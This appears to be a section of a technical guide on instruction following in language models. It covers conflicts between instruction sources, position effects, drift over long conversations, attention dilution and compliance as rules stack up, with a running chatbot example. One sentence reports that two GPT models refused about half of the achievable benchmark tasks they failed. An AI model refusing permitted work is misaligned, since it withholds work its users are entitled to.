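Some developers assume that when instructions conflict, the model follows the latest one. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested this in coding agents. These agents receive instructions from the system prompt, the user's request, descriptions of tools, descriptions of skills (reusable sets of instructions), and project files such as CLAUDE.md, which developers keep with their code.

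The researchers took four pairs of incompatible style rules and put the two rules of each pair in different places. They ran each pair in both directions, in separate sessions. Nine models produced 916 runs, of which 889 had a clear winner. For each model, the researchers ranked the five places by how many of these conflicts they won, with 1 as the best rank:

| Where the rule stood | Average rank |
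|---|---|
| System prompt | 2.22 |
| Project file | 2.22 |
| User's request | 2.22 |
| Tool description | 3.78 |
| Skill description | 4.56 |

The user's request tied with the system prompt and the project file even though it comes last in the prompt, so the latest instruction does not always take precedence.

The researchers also estimated a strength for each place a rule can appear, using the formula that reward models use for preferences. The strengths were 0.57 for the system prompt, 0.60 for the user's request and −1.29 for the skill description. A rule in the system prompt would therefore beat one in the user's request about 49% of the time and one in a skill description about 87% of the time.

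This tie differs from what Geng and colleagues found in older models, which mostly followed the user. The tie is an average, and when Huang and colleagues analyzed the nine models separately, only six reproduced the overall ordering. Position may still have an effect, because training that ranks system text above user text could cancel out an advantage of coming last.

Models usually follow rules in skill descriptions when no other instruction conflicts with them, even though these rules tend to lose conflicts. In the main part of Harness-IF, where the rules didn't conflict, twelve models followed 78.6% of the rules in skill descriptions and 73.6% of those in system prompts. The two places held different kinds of rules, so the difference doesn't show that moving a rule to a skill description would help.

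When both rules are in the same instruction, they have equal authority, but models are more likely to follow the later one. *ConInstruct* (2025) found this by adding a conflicting rule before or after the original. This need not be a weakness, since OpenAI's Model Spec also lets a later message override an earlier one of the same rank. If the shop's prompt opens with "NO MARKDOWN" and the second page has "give return options as bullets", the model may reasonably treat the second rule as an exception. Moving "NO MARKDOWN" to the end might help, but removing the contradiction is better.

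### One rule on five different lines

McMillan tested position in a more realistic setting with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads a project's CLAUDE.md file at the start of each session. McMillan used this file to tell the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit. The agent never added this comment without the file, so every occurrence showed that it was following the instruction.

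The study covered 1,650 sessions, which produced 16,050 functions. Its main part used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and varied four features of the configuration files, with 50 sessions per condition:

| Feature | Conditions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Line of the instruction, out of 250 | 2, 63, 128, 187 or 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
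| Number of files | 1, 2 or 4 | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting instruction in another file | Absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the four features had a statistically detectable effect. Compliance was highest with the directive at the top, lowest with it at the bottom and nearly flat in between, so the results for position don't form a U.

McMillan's results don't rule out a useful advantage for the top line either. McMillan concludes that position effects above about six percentage points are unlikely, but six points is only the margin of error. The measured difference between the top and the bottom was 5.9 points, so the interval runs from about zero to 12. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because functions from the same session are not independent. The evidence against an effect is stronger for file length and for the contradicting instruction, where a separate statistical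 analysis favored no effect by at least ten to one.

The contradicting instruction told the agent not to put non-documentation comments inside functions. It may have had so little effect because it was general, while the original instruction was specific and came with a reason.

Other differences were much larger. Compliance was 45.1% when the agent reorganized an existing sidebar and 71.3% when it built a new analytics page, although both tasks involved a similar number of functions. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 12.8 points less often than Sonnet 4.6 with the same file.

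Compliance also tended to fall as the agent wrote more code. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6% on average. At that rate, ten more functions would reduce compliance from 70% to about 57%. The decline was uneven, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall downward trend. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analyzing the data, so it needs a separate test. If it holds, how much a model has already written may matter more than which line the rule is on, and long conversations can put far more text between a rule and the answer.

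### Why the results differ

Two further experiments found almost no effect of position. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) shuffled the order of rules and found that position explained less than 0.1% of the variance in compliance. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) tested lists of up to ten instructions and found no consistent relationship between position and compliance across models.

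Position can explain only a small share of the variance and still make a difference that a developer would notice, because whether an answer passes or fails depends on many other things. For a rule that models follow half the time, in a list of twelve, 0.1% of the variance corresponds to a difference of about five percentage points between the first and last positions. That is similar to the gap between the top and bottom lines in McMillan's study.

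Averaging across models can also hide position effects, because opposite effects can cancel out. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which models had to include a list of given words in a text. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2-13B included the early words more often, while Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B favored the late ones. Because the Llama models differed, a model's maker is a poor guide to its position effect. MOSAIC found primacy in Llama-3.1-8B, although the closely related Llama-3-8B favored late words in Li and colleagues' experiment.

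The effect of position also depends on the number of rules. According to Kutomanov, IFScale, a benchmark, compared error rates in the first and last thirds of a list of instructions. The two rates were similar in short lists. At 150 to 200 instructions, models made clearly more errors on the late ones, but in the longest lists, of up to 500, errors were again spread evenly. A dozen rules, as in the shop's prompt, would be in the range where IFScale found little effect.

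The effect of position also depends on the kind of rule, as Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Order Matters*. They combined 200 writing tasks with sets of seven rules and presented each set in 12 orders. To describe an order, they first ranked the rules by how often models broke them. They then compared every pair of rules with the order from hardest to easiest:

CDDI = (pairs in hard-to-easy order − pairs in easy-to-hard order) / all pairs

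The index runs from 1, when the rules are ordered from hardest to easiest, to −1, when that order is reversed. With three rules in the order hardest, easiest, medium, two pairs are in hard-to-easy order and one is not, so the index is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33.

Most models did better with the hardest rules first. These are the compliance rates for Llama-3-8B:

| Type of rule | Easiest first | Hardest first |
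|---|---|---|
| Language of the answer | 28.2% | 67.1% |
| Punctuation | 23.3% | 53.1% |
| Format | 71.1% | 78.0% |
| How the answer starts or ends | 62.9% | 57.4% |
| Content | 81.2% | 74.6% |
| All rules | 53.3% | 61.0% |

Language and punctuation rules were among the hardest, and compliance with them rose when they moved toward the front. Compliance with content rules, which were among the easiest, fell somewhat when they moved back. These two results look like a primacy effect, but compliance with format rules also rose, even though they were relatively easy and most of them presumably moved back. A study that shuffles its rules and reports only the average for each position would not show these differences between types of rule.

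The gap was larger when the rules were sent one message at a time, reaching about 25 points for two Llama models. All six models in this experiment are now old, and the rules were in the user's message, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

### Testing position by swapping two rules

These results suggest that moving the directive in a prompt like the shop's will probably change compliance by a few points, but they don't show whether compliance will rise or fall. The developer can test this by swapping the directive with another rule of similar length.

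In version A, "NO MARKDOWN" is the first line of the system prompt and "Keep answers under 80 words" is the last. Version B swaps those two lines and changes nothing else. The developer runs both versions on the same customer questions and checks every answer against both rules. As in the earlier tests, the questions should be ones the model answers in Markdown when the directive is absent.

Suppose these are the results (the numbers are invented):

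| Rule | First | Last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Markdown | 88% | 80% | +8 points |
| Under 80 words | 70% | 74% | −4 points |

The average position effect is (8 − 4) / 2 = 2 points in favor of the first line, but this average would be a poor basis for a decision because the two rules do better in different positions. The developer should keep "NO MARKDOWN" first and put the word limit last. If both rules had done better in first place, the model would appear to have a general primacy effect, and the more important rule should go first.

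If compliance is around 80%, a test with 200 answers per version can detect a difference of about 8 percentage points, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 500 answers per version. If a test of that size finds no difference, the developer can put the directive wherever it is easiest to maintain.

A test of whether it helps to put the directive first should keep the directive in the system prompt, because moving it to the user's message also changes its role. Eliav put the same block of 160 rules either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message, so the rules came before the task both times. Compliance was 6.6 points higher with the rules in the user's message than in the system prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 8.7 points lower for Gemini 3.5 Flash. For Claude Sonnet 5, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

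## What happens to the directive as the conversation grows

Each new message adds text between the "NO MARKDOWN" directive and the next answer, wherever the directive appears in the system prompt. A model may follow the directive for several questions and then stop, which researchers call instruction drift. One possible reason is that the directive gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the text grows. Another is that the model's earlier answers become examples of how to reply.

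### How attention dilution works

Attention dilution is simplest to calculate for uniform attention, in which a head scores all tokens equally. Each token in a context of n tokens then has a weight of 1/n, and a directive of P tokens has a share of P/n. A 30-token directive gets 30/800 = 3.75% of the attention when the conversation is 800 tokens long, and 30/12,800 ≈ 0.23% when it reaches 12,800 tokens.

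A head can offset this by scoring the directive higher than the other text. If each token of the directive scores b points more than every other token, the directive's share is

share = P·eᵇ / (P·eᵇ + n − P)

Restoring the original 3.75% in the longer context requires eᵇ = 12,770/770 = 16.6, so b is about 2.8. Each further doubling of the context adds about 0.7 to the required b.

Training teaches attention heads to score some tokens far above others, so real attention isn't uniform. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores that a token assigns in Pythia-160m, a small open model. The median gap was about 2 before training and 17 to 18 in the early layers afterward, so an advantage of 2.8 is well within the model's range. But training also taught the first layer to favor recent tokens, which works against text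 at the start of the prompt. The formula P/n therefore indicates that attention to the directive tends to fall as the conversation grows, but not how much attention a particular model will pay to it.

### Drift within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." The 100 system prompts they used included rules about answer formats and languages. In each round, they also replaced the simulated user's message with a test question and had a short program score the answer from 0 to 1. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B on average followed its system prompt less and less as the rounds went on, and it gradually took up the other copy's instructions as well. They proposed that this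 drift happens because the model's attention to the system prompt falls.

The researchers then tracked one attention head in the smaller Llama 2 7B through 12 conversations. The system prompt's share of attention stayed roughly level while the model wrote an answer and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If attention had been spread evenly over all the text, the share would have declined smoothly regardless of turns. Using a simplified transformer, the researchers showed that this stepwise pattern might occur because the model's own words stay close to what is already in the context, while the user's words bring in something new.

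As Li and colleagues point out, these measurements show only that attention and compliance fall together. To test whether attention affects compliance, they increased attention to the system prompt with a method called split-softmax. If π is the system prompt's share of a head's attention, split-softmax replaces π with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights so the total stays at one. With k = 0.54, a share of 0.23% becomes about 3.8%, close to the directive's share in the 800-token context.

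Split-softmax made the 70B model follow its system prompt more consistently, but stronger settings lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. For the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax matched or beat repeating the system prompt during the conversation, although repetition worked better in later turns. More attention to the system prompt can therefore improve compliance, but this doesn't prove that lost attention caused the drift, because extra attention might also help an instruction that had weakened for some other reason.

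### How quickly a prompt's influence fades

Xiang measured the prompt's influence in the activations instead of the attention weights. Different prompts normally lead to different answers, so the activations may differ only because the answers do. To avoid this, Xiang added the same human-written text after both prompts in each pair, so any remaining difference in the activations must come from the prompts. Some pairs differed in a single word, and others were unrelated sentences.

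The difference shrank roughly as a power law:

difference ∝ t^(−α)

Here t is the number of tokens since the prompt, and α = 1 is the rate at which the prompt's share shrinks under uniform attention. In trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. At those rates, the difference at the 1,024th token is 14% to 22% of what it was at the 64th, compared with 6% for α = 1. Unrelated sentences faded at almost the same rate as sentences that differed in one word, so a more distinctive prompt starts with more influence but loses it about as fast.

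In what Xiang calls relay, a later token gets the prompt's information indirectly, from the tokens in between. Untrained models depend mostly on relay, and their α is only about 0.2 to 0.5. Training weakens relay, so the prompt's influence fades faster in trained models.

The theorem in the paper's title sets an upper limit on the difference for a model with L layers and a prompt of P tokens:

difference ≤ C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

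The right-hand side approaches zero as t grows, so for any given later text, the prompt's direct influence on the next token must eventually vanish. But the constant C is so large that this limit is informative only when t is much larger than P·e^Δ, where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. For a 30-token directive and a gap of 17, P·e^Δ is about 700 million tokens, far beyond realistic lengths. The theorem doesn't predict the exponents of 0.55 to 0.7, which are measurements.

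To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang added a bonus to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens. The bonus grew with the context, and at full strength it would exactly cancel the dilution under uniform attention. As a control, an equally long piece of text right after the prompt got the same bonus instead. These are the results for the last layer of trained Pythia-160m, with the cost given as the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

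| Bonus | α | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | – |
| Half strength, on the prompt | 0.48 | 2.6% |
| Full strength, on the prompt | 0.25 | 16.1% |
| Full strength, on the control text | 0.53 | 10.3% |

The full bonus removed most of the fading, and the control had a much smaller effect, so general damage to the model can't explain the result. Adjusting the bonus for each head stopped the fading entirely but raised perplexity by at least 140%.

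The bonus also improved compliance. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. With the half-strength bonus, the share of samples entirely in French rose from 31% to 94%. But models also began to write about the instruction itself. In the 1.5B version, the share of outputs that did this in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%, partly because the test made the model keep writing after its story had ended. In the shop, an answer about parcels might similarly end with remarks about not using Markdown. A constant bonus of the same average size worked as well as one that grew with the context.

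Xiang's measurements also confirm that attention weights are a poor measure of influence. Like the first token, separators inside the prompt received much of the trained model's attention, but the separators carried no information specific to the prompt. Attention to the prompt predicted the fading only during a short phase of training.

In *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) studied models with up to 13 billion parameters and found that the prompt received almost no attention in contexts of 1,446 tokens and much more in contexts of 192. This fits dilution, but they measured average attention in the last layer, which can't show how much influence the prompt has lost.

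Xiang's exponents come from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and no chat training. The prompt's influence may decline at a different rate in models trained on conversations.

### An instruction from the previous turn

Dilution is gradual, but an instruction can lose much of its effect after a single turn. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, studied how easily models give in when a user disputes their answer. In their tests, the user asks a question, the model answers, and the user objects. An instruction to be brief is either in the objection or in the original question. The researchers recorded the length of the model's reply to the objection, in characters:

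| Model and task | Instruction in the objection | Instruction in the question | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 1 | 284 | 483 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | 1 | 9 | 478 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 1 | 1 | 492 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, open questions | 175 | 509 | 915 |
| Qwen3-4B, open questions | 276 | 797 | 1,495 |

In the multiple-choice test, Llama-3.1-8B replied with a single letter when the instruction was in the latest message, but with a short explanation when it was one turn earlier. Qwen3-4B replied with one letter either way. The instruction's wording differed slightly between the two positions, which could explain part of the effect. In the test with open questions, the wording was identical in both positions, and both models wrote nearly three times as much when the instruction came earlier.

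Only one answer and one objection separate the two positions, so dilution can hardly explain the difference. A more likely reason is that "Just give me the correct answer" sounds like a request about one question, and such a request no longer applies once the model has answered. The word "ALWAYS" in the shop's directive makes clear that it covers every answer. A model should therefore be more likely to keep following a standing rule in a system prompt than these instructions, which were all in user messages.

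### Earlier answers as examples

Language models readily continue a pattern in the prompt, even without an instruction to do so. In a conversation, the prompt includes the model's earlier answers. If the shop's assistant replies once in bullets, the prompt for its next answer contains an example of that format.

Xiang found a similar effect with language when the models wrote their own text after the prompt. After 512 tokens, a simple classifier given only a short stretch of this text could still identify which of two languages the prompt was in, with 81% to 84% accuracy. It could no longer detect differences in detail, phrasing or genre. But when the same human-written text followed both prompts, the language difference faded from the activations much as a one-word difference did. So the models seem to have stayed in the prompt's language mainly because their own earlier words were in it.

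Format is as visible in the text as language, so it probably persists in the same way. If so, a few plain answers at the start would help keep later ones plain, and one answer in Markdown would make the next more likely to use Markdown.

In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of copying in models that carry out tasks over many steps. As the history grew, the models attended more to their own previous replies, about as much to the user's messages, and less to the system prompt. Each new token also attended strongly to tokens at about the same position in earlier replies, a pattern that fits copying.

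The researchers then deleted all but the latest exchange whenever the history reached 12 exchanges. Across eight tasks, such as navigating a maze, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 54.4 to 68.9 and GPT-4o mini's from 64.6 to 71.1. But deleting the history also shortens the context and brings the system prompt closer to the answer, so reduced copying may not explain the whole gain.

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that a model's final answer stays close to its previous reply whether the conversation so far has been good or bad, and that most failures in multi-turn conversations start in earlier replies.

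An experiment in *DIAL* (2026) also suggests that dilution isn't the only cause of drift. DIAL strengthens a requested feature inside the model at every token, so distance from the instruction shouldn't weaken it, but the feature still weakened over ten turns. The model's earlier answers may have contributed, and so may DIAL's training, which used only single-turn responses. Training on long contexts reduced the drift.

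*IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models follow formatting rules in IHEval's one-turn and two-turn conversations. Adding a second turn did no harm when the instructions didn't conflict. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.1% with one turn and 65.9% with two, and two Qwen3 models did slightly better with two. In a Llama model trained with Wu and colleagues' role embeddings, compliance was lowest when the user contradicted the system prompt in both turns, as in the original IHEval results. Liu and colleagues attribute this largely to a history that reinforces the user's format. But that history contains both the user's earlier request and the model's earlier answer, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

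The study also measured influence without attention weights, by removing all the text from one role and calculating how much this changed the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer. When the model with role embeddings followed the system prompt in a single turn, the system prompt usually had more influence than the user's text. In multi-turn conversations, the system prompt no longer had more influence on average, even when the model complied. Part of this shift may be because longer conversations contain more user text.

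A small calculation shows how copying could affect the shop. Suppose the assistant uses Markdown in 5% of the answers that follow a plain one, but in 60% of those that follow one in Markdown (both figures are invented). If mₜ is the chance that answer t contains Markdown, then

mₜ₊₁ = 0.60 mₜ + 0.05 (1 − mₜ)

The chance of a violation starts at 5%, rises to 7.8%, 9.3% and 10.1% over the next three answers, and levels off at about 11%. Copying would therefore roughly double the violation rate. Violations would also come in runs of 2.5 answers on average, so a few customers would see Markdown repeatedly while most saw none. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found drift settling at a stable level.

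None of these experiments compared conversations that differed only in whether the earlier answers used Markdown. The shop's developer can make that comparison by extending the earlier test of the conversation history to four versions, with two or twenty exchanges and the assistant's answers in plain text or Markdown. If compliance differs between the two formats at the same length, that suggests the model is copying its earlier answers. If compliance is lower after twenty plain-text exchanges than after two, length matters even when there is no Markdown to copy.

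### How much current models drift

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations, using rules taken from real chats. When the user gave one rule in the first message, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12%. When the user replaced the rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even late in the conversation. The models could therefore still follow a recent instruction in a long context, but had more trouble with an old one.

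Truncation may explain some of the decline. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software kept only the most recent part, which might no longer include the rule. In another version of the test, the user added or replaced rules at random, and no current rule was more than 15 turns old. Accuracy still fell by 27% on average and by 9% for Gemini, although the growing number of rules could account for some of that drop.

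Other tests without conflicting instructions found only mild drift. In Xiang's eight-turn conversations, the system prompt told Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer in French while the user wrote in English. The French share fell from 90% in the first reply to between 81% and 87% in later ones, and in 78% of the conversations the model never left French. The decline can be much steeper when the user asks for something else, as Kariyappa and Suh found when the user asked Gemma-4-31B to switch from English to French.

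Drift also affects leading commercial models. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play students with ADHD in 28-turn conversations. The models drifted from the role, and none of the reminders the researchers tried fully stopped the drift. The researchers used only personas with moderate or strong symptoms, because drift is negligible for milder ones and for a model's default persona.

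Drift may therefore depend on how much an instruction changes a model's usual behavior. "NO MARKDOWN" requires a bigger change from a model that normally writes in bullets than from GPT-5 in the API, which uses no Markdown by default.

Leins and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models still answered direct questions in line with their persona, even though their behavior in open conversation had changed. Asking the shop's assistant late in a conversation whether it may use Markdown is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will.

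OpenAI's guide to GPT-5, which a user quotes in *FYI*, says that models occasionally follow a system prompt's Markdown instructions less well as a conversation gets longer. It recommends repeating the instruction every three to five user messages, but gives no figures. Starting with GPT-6.2, the Responses API places the "instructions" field after the conversation, according to OpenAI's *prompt guidance*, so a directive sent there stays close to the next answer however long the conversation gets.

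## Hard tasks and many rules at once

The shop's assistant may answer in plain text when one customer asks which carriers the shop uses, but use bullets when another asks how to return a damaged gift from abroad. This can happen even in the first message of each conversation, with the formatting instruction in the same place, so that only the question differs.

A harder question usually needs a longer answer, and every extra sentence is another chance to break the formatting rule. If a model told to write plain text slips into Markdown in 1% of sentences, independently, a five-sentence answer will contain no Markdown 95% of the time, and a 40-sentence answer only 67% of the time. A hard question can also prompt a particular format, such as numbered steps. Working out the content may also weaken the rule's influence on each token, though this is harder to demonstrate.

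### Adding a second task

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, compares these failures to lapses of prospective memory. That is the psychologists' term for remembering to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way home, and people get worse at it when they are busy. Mittal took 90 prompts from IFEval, six for each of 15 types of rule. Each asks for a piece of writing and sets a rule for it. Mittal then appended a second task with the words "Additionally, please also complete the following". Short programs checked the answers to more than 8,000 prompts in all. These are the compliance rates:

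| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0% | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| News article to summarize | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

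Mittal reports a drop of 2 to 21 points, but in this table it ranges from about 1 to 19.5. Compliance was lowest with five arithmetic problems in all three models, though DeepSeek did better with three problems than with one. The conditions with several problems also had fewer answers. For o4-mini with five problems, the 95% interval runs from 54% to 80%.

The type of rule mattered more than the type of task. These are the changes, in percentage points, when Mittal added one arithmetic problem:

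| Rule | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with an exact phrase | −17 | −50 | −17 |
| Answer in JSON | +6 | −17 | −50 |
| Use an exact number of bullets | −12 | −44 | −11 |
| Write only in capitals | −17 | −17 | −22 |
| Use no commas | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| Avoid certain words | 0 | 0 | +6 |

Each type has six prompts, so a drop of 50 points comes from about three of them, and the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure. Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies at every token, while a required ending applies only after the model has written hundreds of tokens about something else.

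The failed answers suggest that part of the measured drop also comes from doubt about what the rule covers. Mittal read 187 answers in which the model solved the added task but broke a rule it had followed without that task. One prompt asked for a rap song about Alexander the Great that finished with "Peace!" and nothing after it, then for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended the song with "Peace!" and went on to the summary. Another prompt asked for three dog names as bullets, and the model gave three, then used four more bullets to work through the arithmetic in the added task. A reasonable reader could take either rule to cover only the first task. The word "ALWAYS" in the shop's directive largely removes that doubt.

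"NO MARKDOWN" is a ban, and compliance with the two bans in the table stayed high. But a model doing arithmetic has little reason to use a forbidden word, whereas a model explaining a complicated return is likely to want a list of steps. Models probably follow a ban best when the task doesn't call for what it forbids.

### What the reminder changed

Mittal also tried a second prompt that opened with the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION:" and the rule, then gave the question, and ended with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above." Compliance rose to between 90% and 100% in every condition, and was often higher than with the original prompt and no added task.

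The heading and the closing reminder always appeared together, so this doesn't show that an emphatic heading works. The new prompt also left out the original writing task, so the model had one job instead of two. With one arithmetic problem, its answers averaged 317 tokens instead of 624. Leaving out the writing task is enough to remove any doubt about which task the rule covers, and it could explain how compliance rose above the original level.

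In a separate experiment, Mittal gave the models one to five listed rules, with and without the closing reminder. On average, the reminder raised the share of answers that followed every rule by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. With ten prompts per condition, individual results ranged from a gain of 30 points to a loss of 30. Prompts with a single rule already scored close to 100%, so the reminder could improve them only slightly.

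### The cost to the answer itself

Formatting rules can also make the content worse. Adding a rule lowered o4-mini's accuracy on single arithmetic problems from 93.3% to 85.9%, DeepSeek's from 87.8% to 84.4% and Llama's from 94.4% to 83.3%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 6 to 10 points.

On the same task, adding a rule lowered o4-mini's accuracy by about seven points. Mittal's summary gives a much larger fall, from 93% to 27%, but it compares one problem without a rule to three problems with one. Mittal never tested three problems without a rule. If a model had to get all three right, 93% accuracy on each would mean about 80% on the set. Accuracy with five problems was 54%, twice as high as with three, so the number of problems doesn't explain the low figure either.

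*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes how a style rule might cause such errors. The test question asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away to wash the car. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 20 attempts when a ten-line system prompt told it to set out the situation, task, action and result. Jo then put the same method into the 60-line prompt of a real interview-coaching product, which also had rules such as "Lead with specifics". The model was right in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and in six of 20 with another. One answer began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly worked out that the car had to be at the car wash.

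A model writes its answer from left to right, so a rule to state the conclusion first can commit it to a conclusion before it has worked anything out. A separate reasoning step might have prevented this, but Jo's settings had switched it off. The two prompts differed in many ways and the test used only one question, so it can't show which line caused the harm. The shop's developer should still check the content of answers to difficult questions after adding a rule such as "Start with a one-sentence answer".

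### The arithmetic of stacking

Suppose a prompt has n rules and the model follows each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that an answer follows all of them is

P(all) = pⁿ

If a model follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all the rules in 60% of answers when there are ten (0.95¹⁰) and in 36% when there are twenty (0.95²⁰). To follow all twenty in 95% of answers, it would have to follow each rule 99.7% of the time.

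In practice, whether a model follows one rule is related to whether it follows the others. If violations cluster in the same few answers, as they do in AgentIF, more answers are free of violations than if they were spread out. With ten rules that are each followed in 95% of answers, the share of answers that follow all ten can range from 50%, if no two violations fall in the same answer, to 95%, if all the violations fall in the same answers.

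Rules can also interfere with each other. In Mittal's experiment, prompts that combined a word limit with an exact number of bullets scored 15 to 22 points below the average for prompts with two rules.

Models follow each rule less often as more rules are added, so a rate measured for one rule alone also overestimates how often a model will follow a long list. In Mittal's tests without arithmetic, o4-mini followed a single rule every time but followed all of five rules in only 55% of answers. Adding three arithmetic problems lowered that to 32.5%. Llama's rate fell only to 95% with five rules, and to 75% with the arithmetic as well.

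### From one rule to twelve

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* measures this decline in 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A program drew one to twelve rules from a pool of 36 types, discarded combinations that no answer could satisfy, shuffled the remaining rules and attached them to a request, such as one for a short essay on renewable energy. Other programs checked the answers against each rule, making 369,753 checks in total.

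The average share of rules followed in a list of k rules fits a simple formula:

rate(k) = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

Each extra rule thus lowers the rate for each rule to about 92% of what it was. The formula gives 41% for eight rules, which matches the measurements. The share of answers that followed every rule fell much faster, from 71% with one rule to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve. GPT-5.5 did best, staying above 50% with up to six rules. Twelve of the 15 models were below 50% by the third rule.

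These percentages would be too pessimistic for the shop. Many of the rules are puzzles, such as hitting an exact number of characters or writing sentences whose lengths form a palindrome. The rules closer to ordinary formatting show how much the decline depends on the kind of rule:

| Rule | On its own | Average over all list lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
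| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Give an exact number of bullets | 99% | 67% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |

Models followed each of the six rules almost perfectly when it was given alone, so testing one rule at a time would not have revealed which ones they would follow less often in a long list. Compliance fell least for the two bans, as in Mittal's study, and most for rules that a model has to track throughout the answer. The order of the rules hardly mattered.

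Some of the decline comes from the test conditions. Most models could write at most 4,096 tokens, including any visible reasoning. With four times as many, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second. Some models also left out the tags that were supposed to mark the final answer, so the programs that checked the answers checked the reasoning too. About half of the achievable tasks that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro failed were ones they refused to do. A developer who sees compliance drop sharply on hard questions should check whether the software is cutting the answers short.

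According to the study, failures to follow different rules are nearly independent. The correlation between passing one rule and passing another, φ, averaged 0.067, where 0 means the rules are unrelated and 1 means they always pass or fail together. The highest values were for rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, φ was 0.50 for a required number of sentences and an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word, because one extra sentence breaks both.

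Even a small correlation matters in a long list. Suppose some answers are harder than others, so the chance of following each rule varies around an average of 95%. If that chance follows a beta distribution with just enough spread to make φ equal 0.067, about 67% of answers follow all ten rules, compared with 60% under independence. For twenty rules the figures are 52% and 36%. The formula pⁿ is therefore a reasonable estimate for a handful of rules but underestimates compliance with a long list.

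### Tension between rules

*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* tested five open models on 538 requests with two to ten rules each. Llama-3.3-70B followed 88% of the rules when given two and 66% when given ten, while Mixtral-8x7B fell from 56% to 39%. The decline was steeper than in MOSAIC, where most models got worse only beyond 15 rules. A rule's position in the list had no consistent effect, so having more rules in the middle can't explain the drop.

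The researchers had excluded contradictions, such as requiring and banning the same word. They attribute part of the decline to what they call soft conflicts, pairs of rules that are hard but possible to follow together, such as writing 300 words without repeating any. To measure these, they gave the model each pair of rules separately and counted the answers that broke at least one. They then added up the results for each set:

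score = (sum over rules i and j of the share of answers that break i or j) / n

The sum counts each pair twice, and n is the number of rules in the set. For Llama-3.3-70B, the average score rose from 0.24 with two rules to 2.03 with ten. The model complied less with sets that had higher scores.

But the score rises with the number of rules even if they don't interfere with each other. In a set of ten, each rule has nine partners instead of one, and 2.03 / 9 = 0.23, so the average pair was no harder than in a set of two. The score also counts failures not caused by tension between rules. Two unrelated rules, each followed 88% of the time, would lead to at least one violation in 1 − 0.88² = 23% of answers, almost the 24% the researchers measured. The score is useful for predicting which sets of rules will cause trouble, but it mostly reflects how hard the individual rules are.

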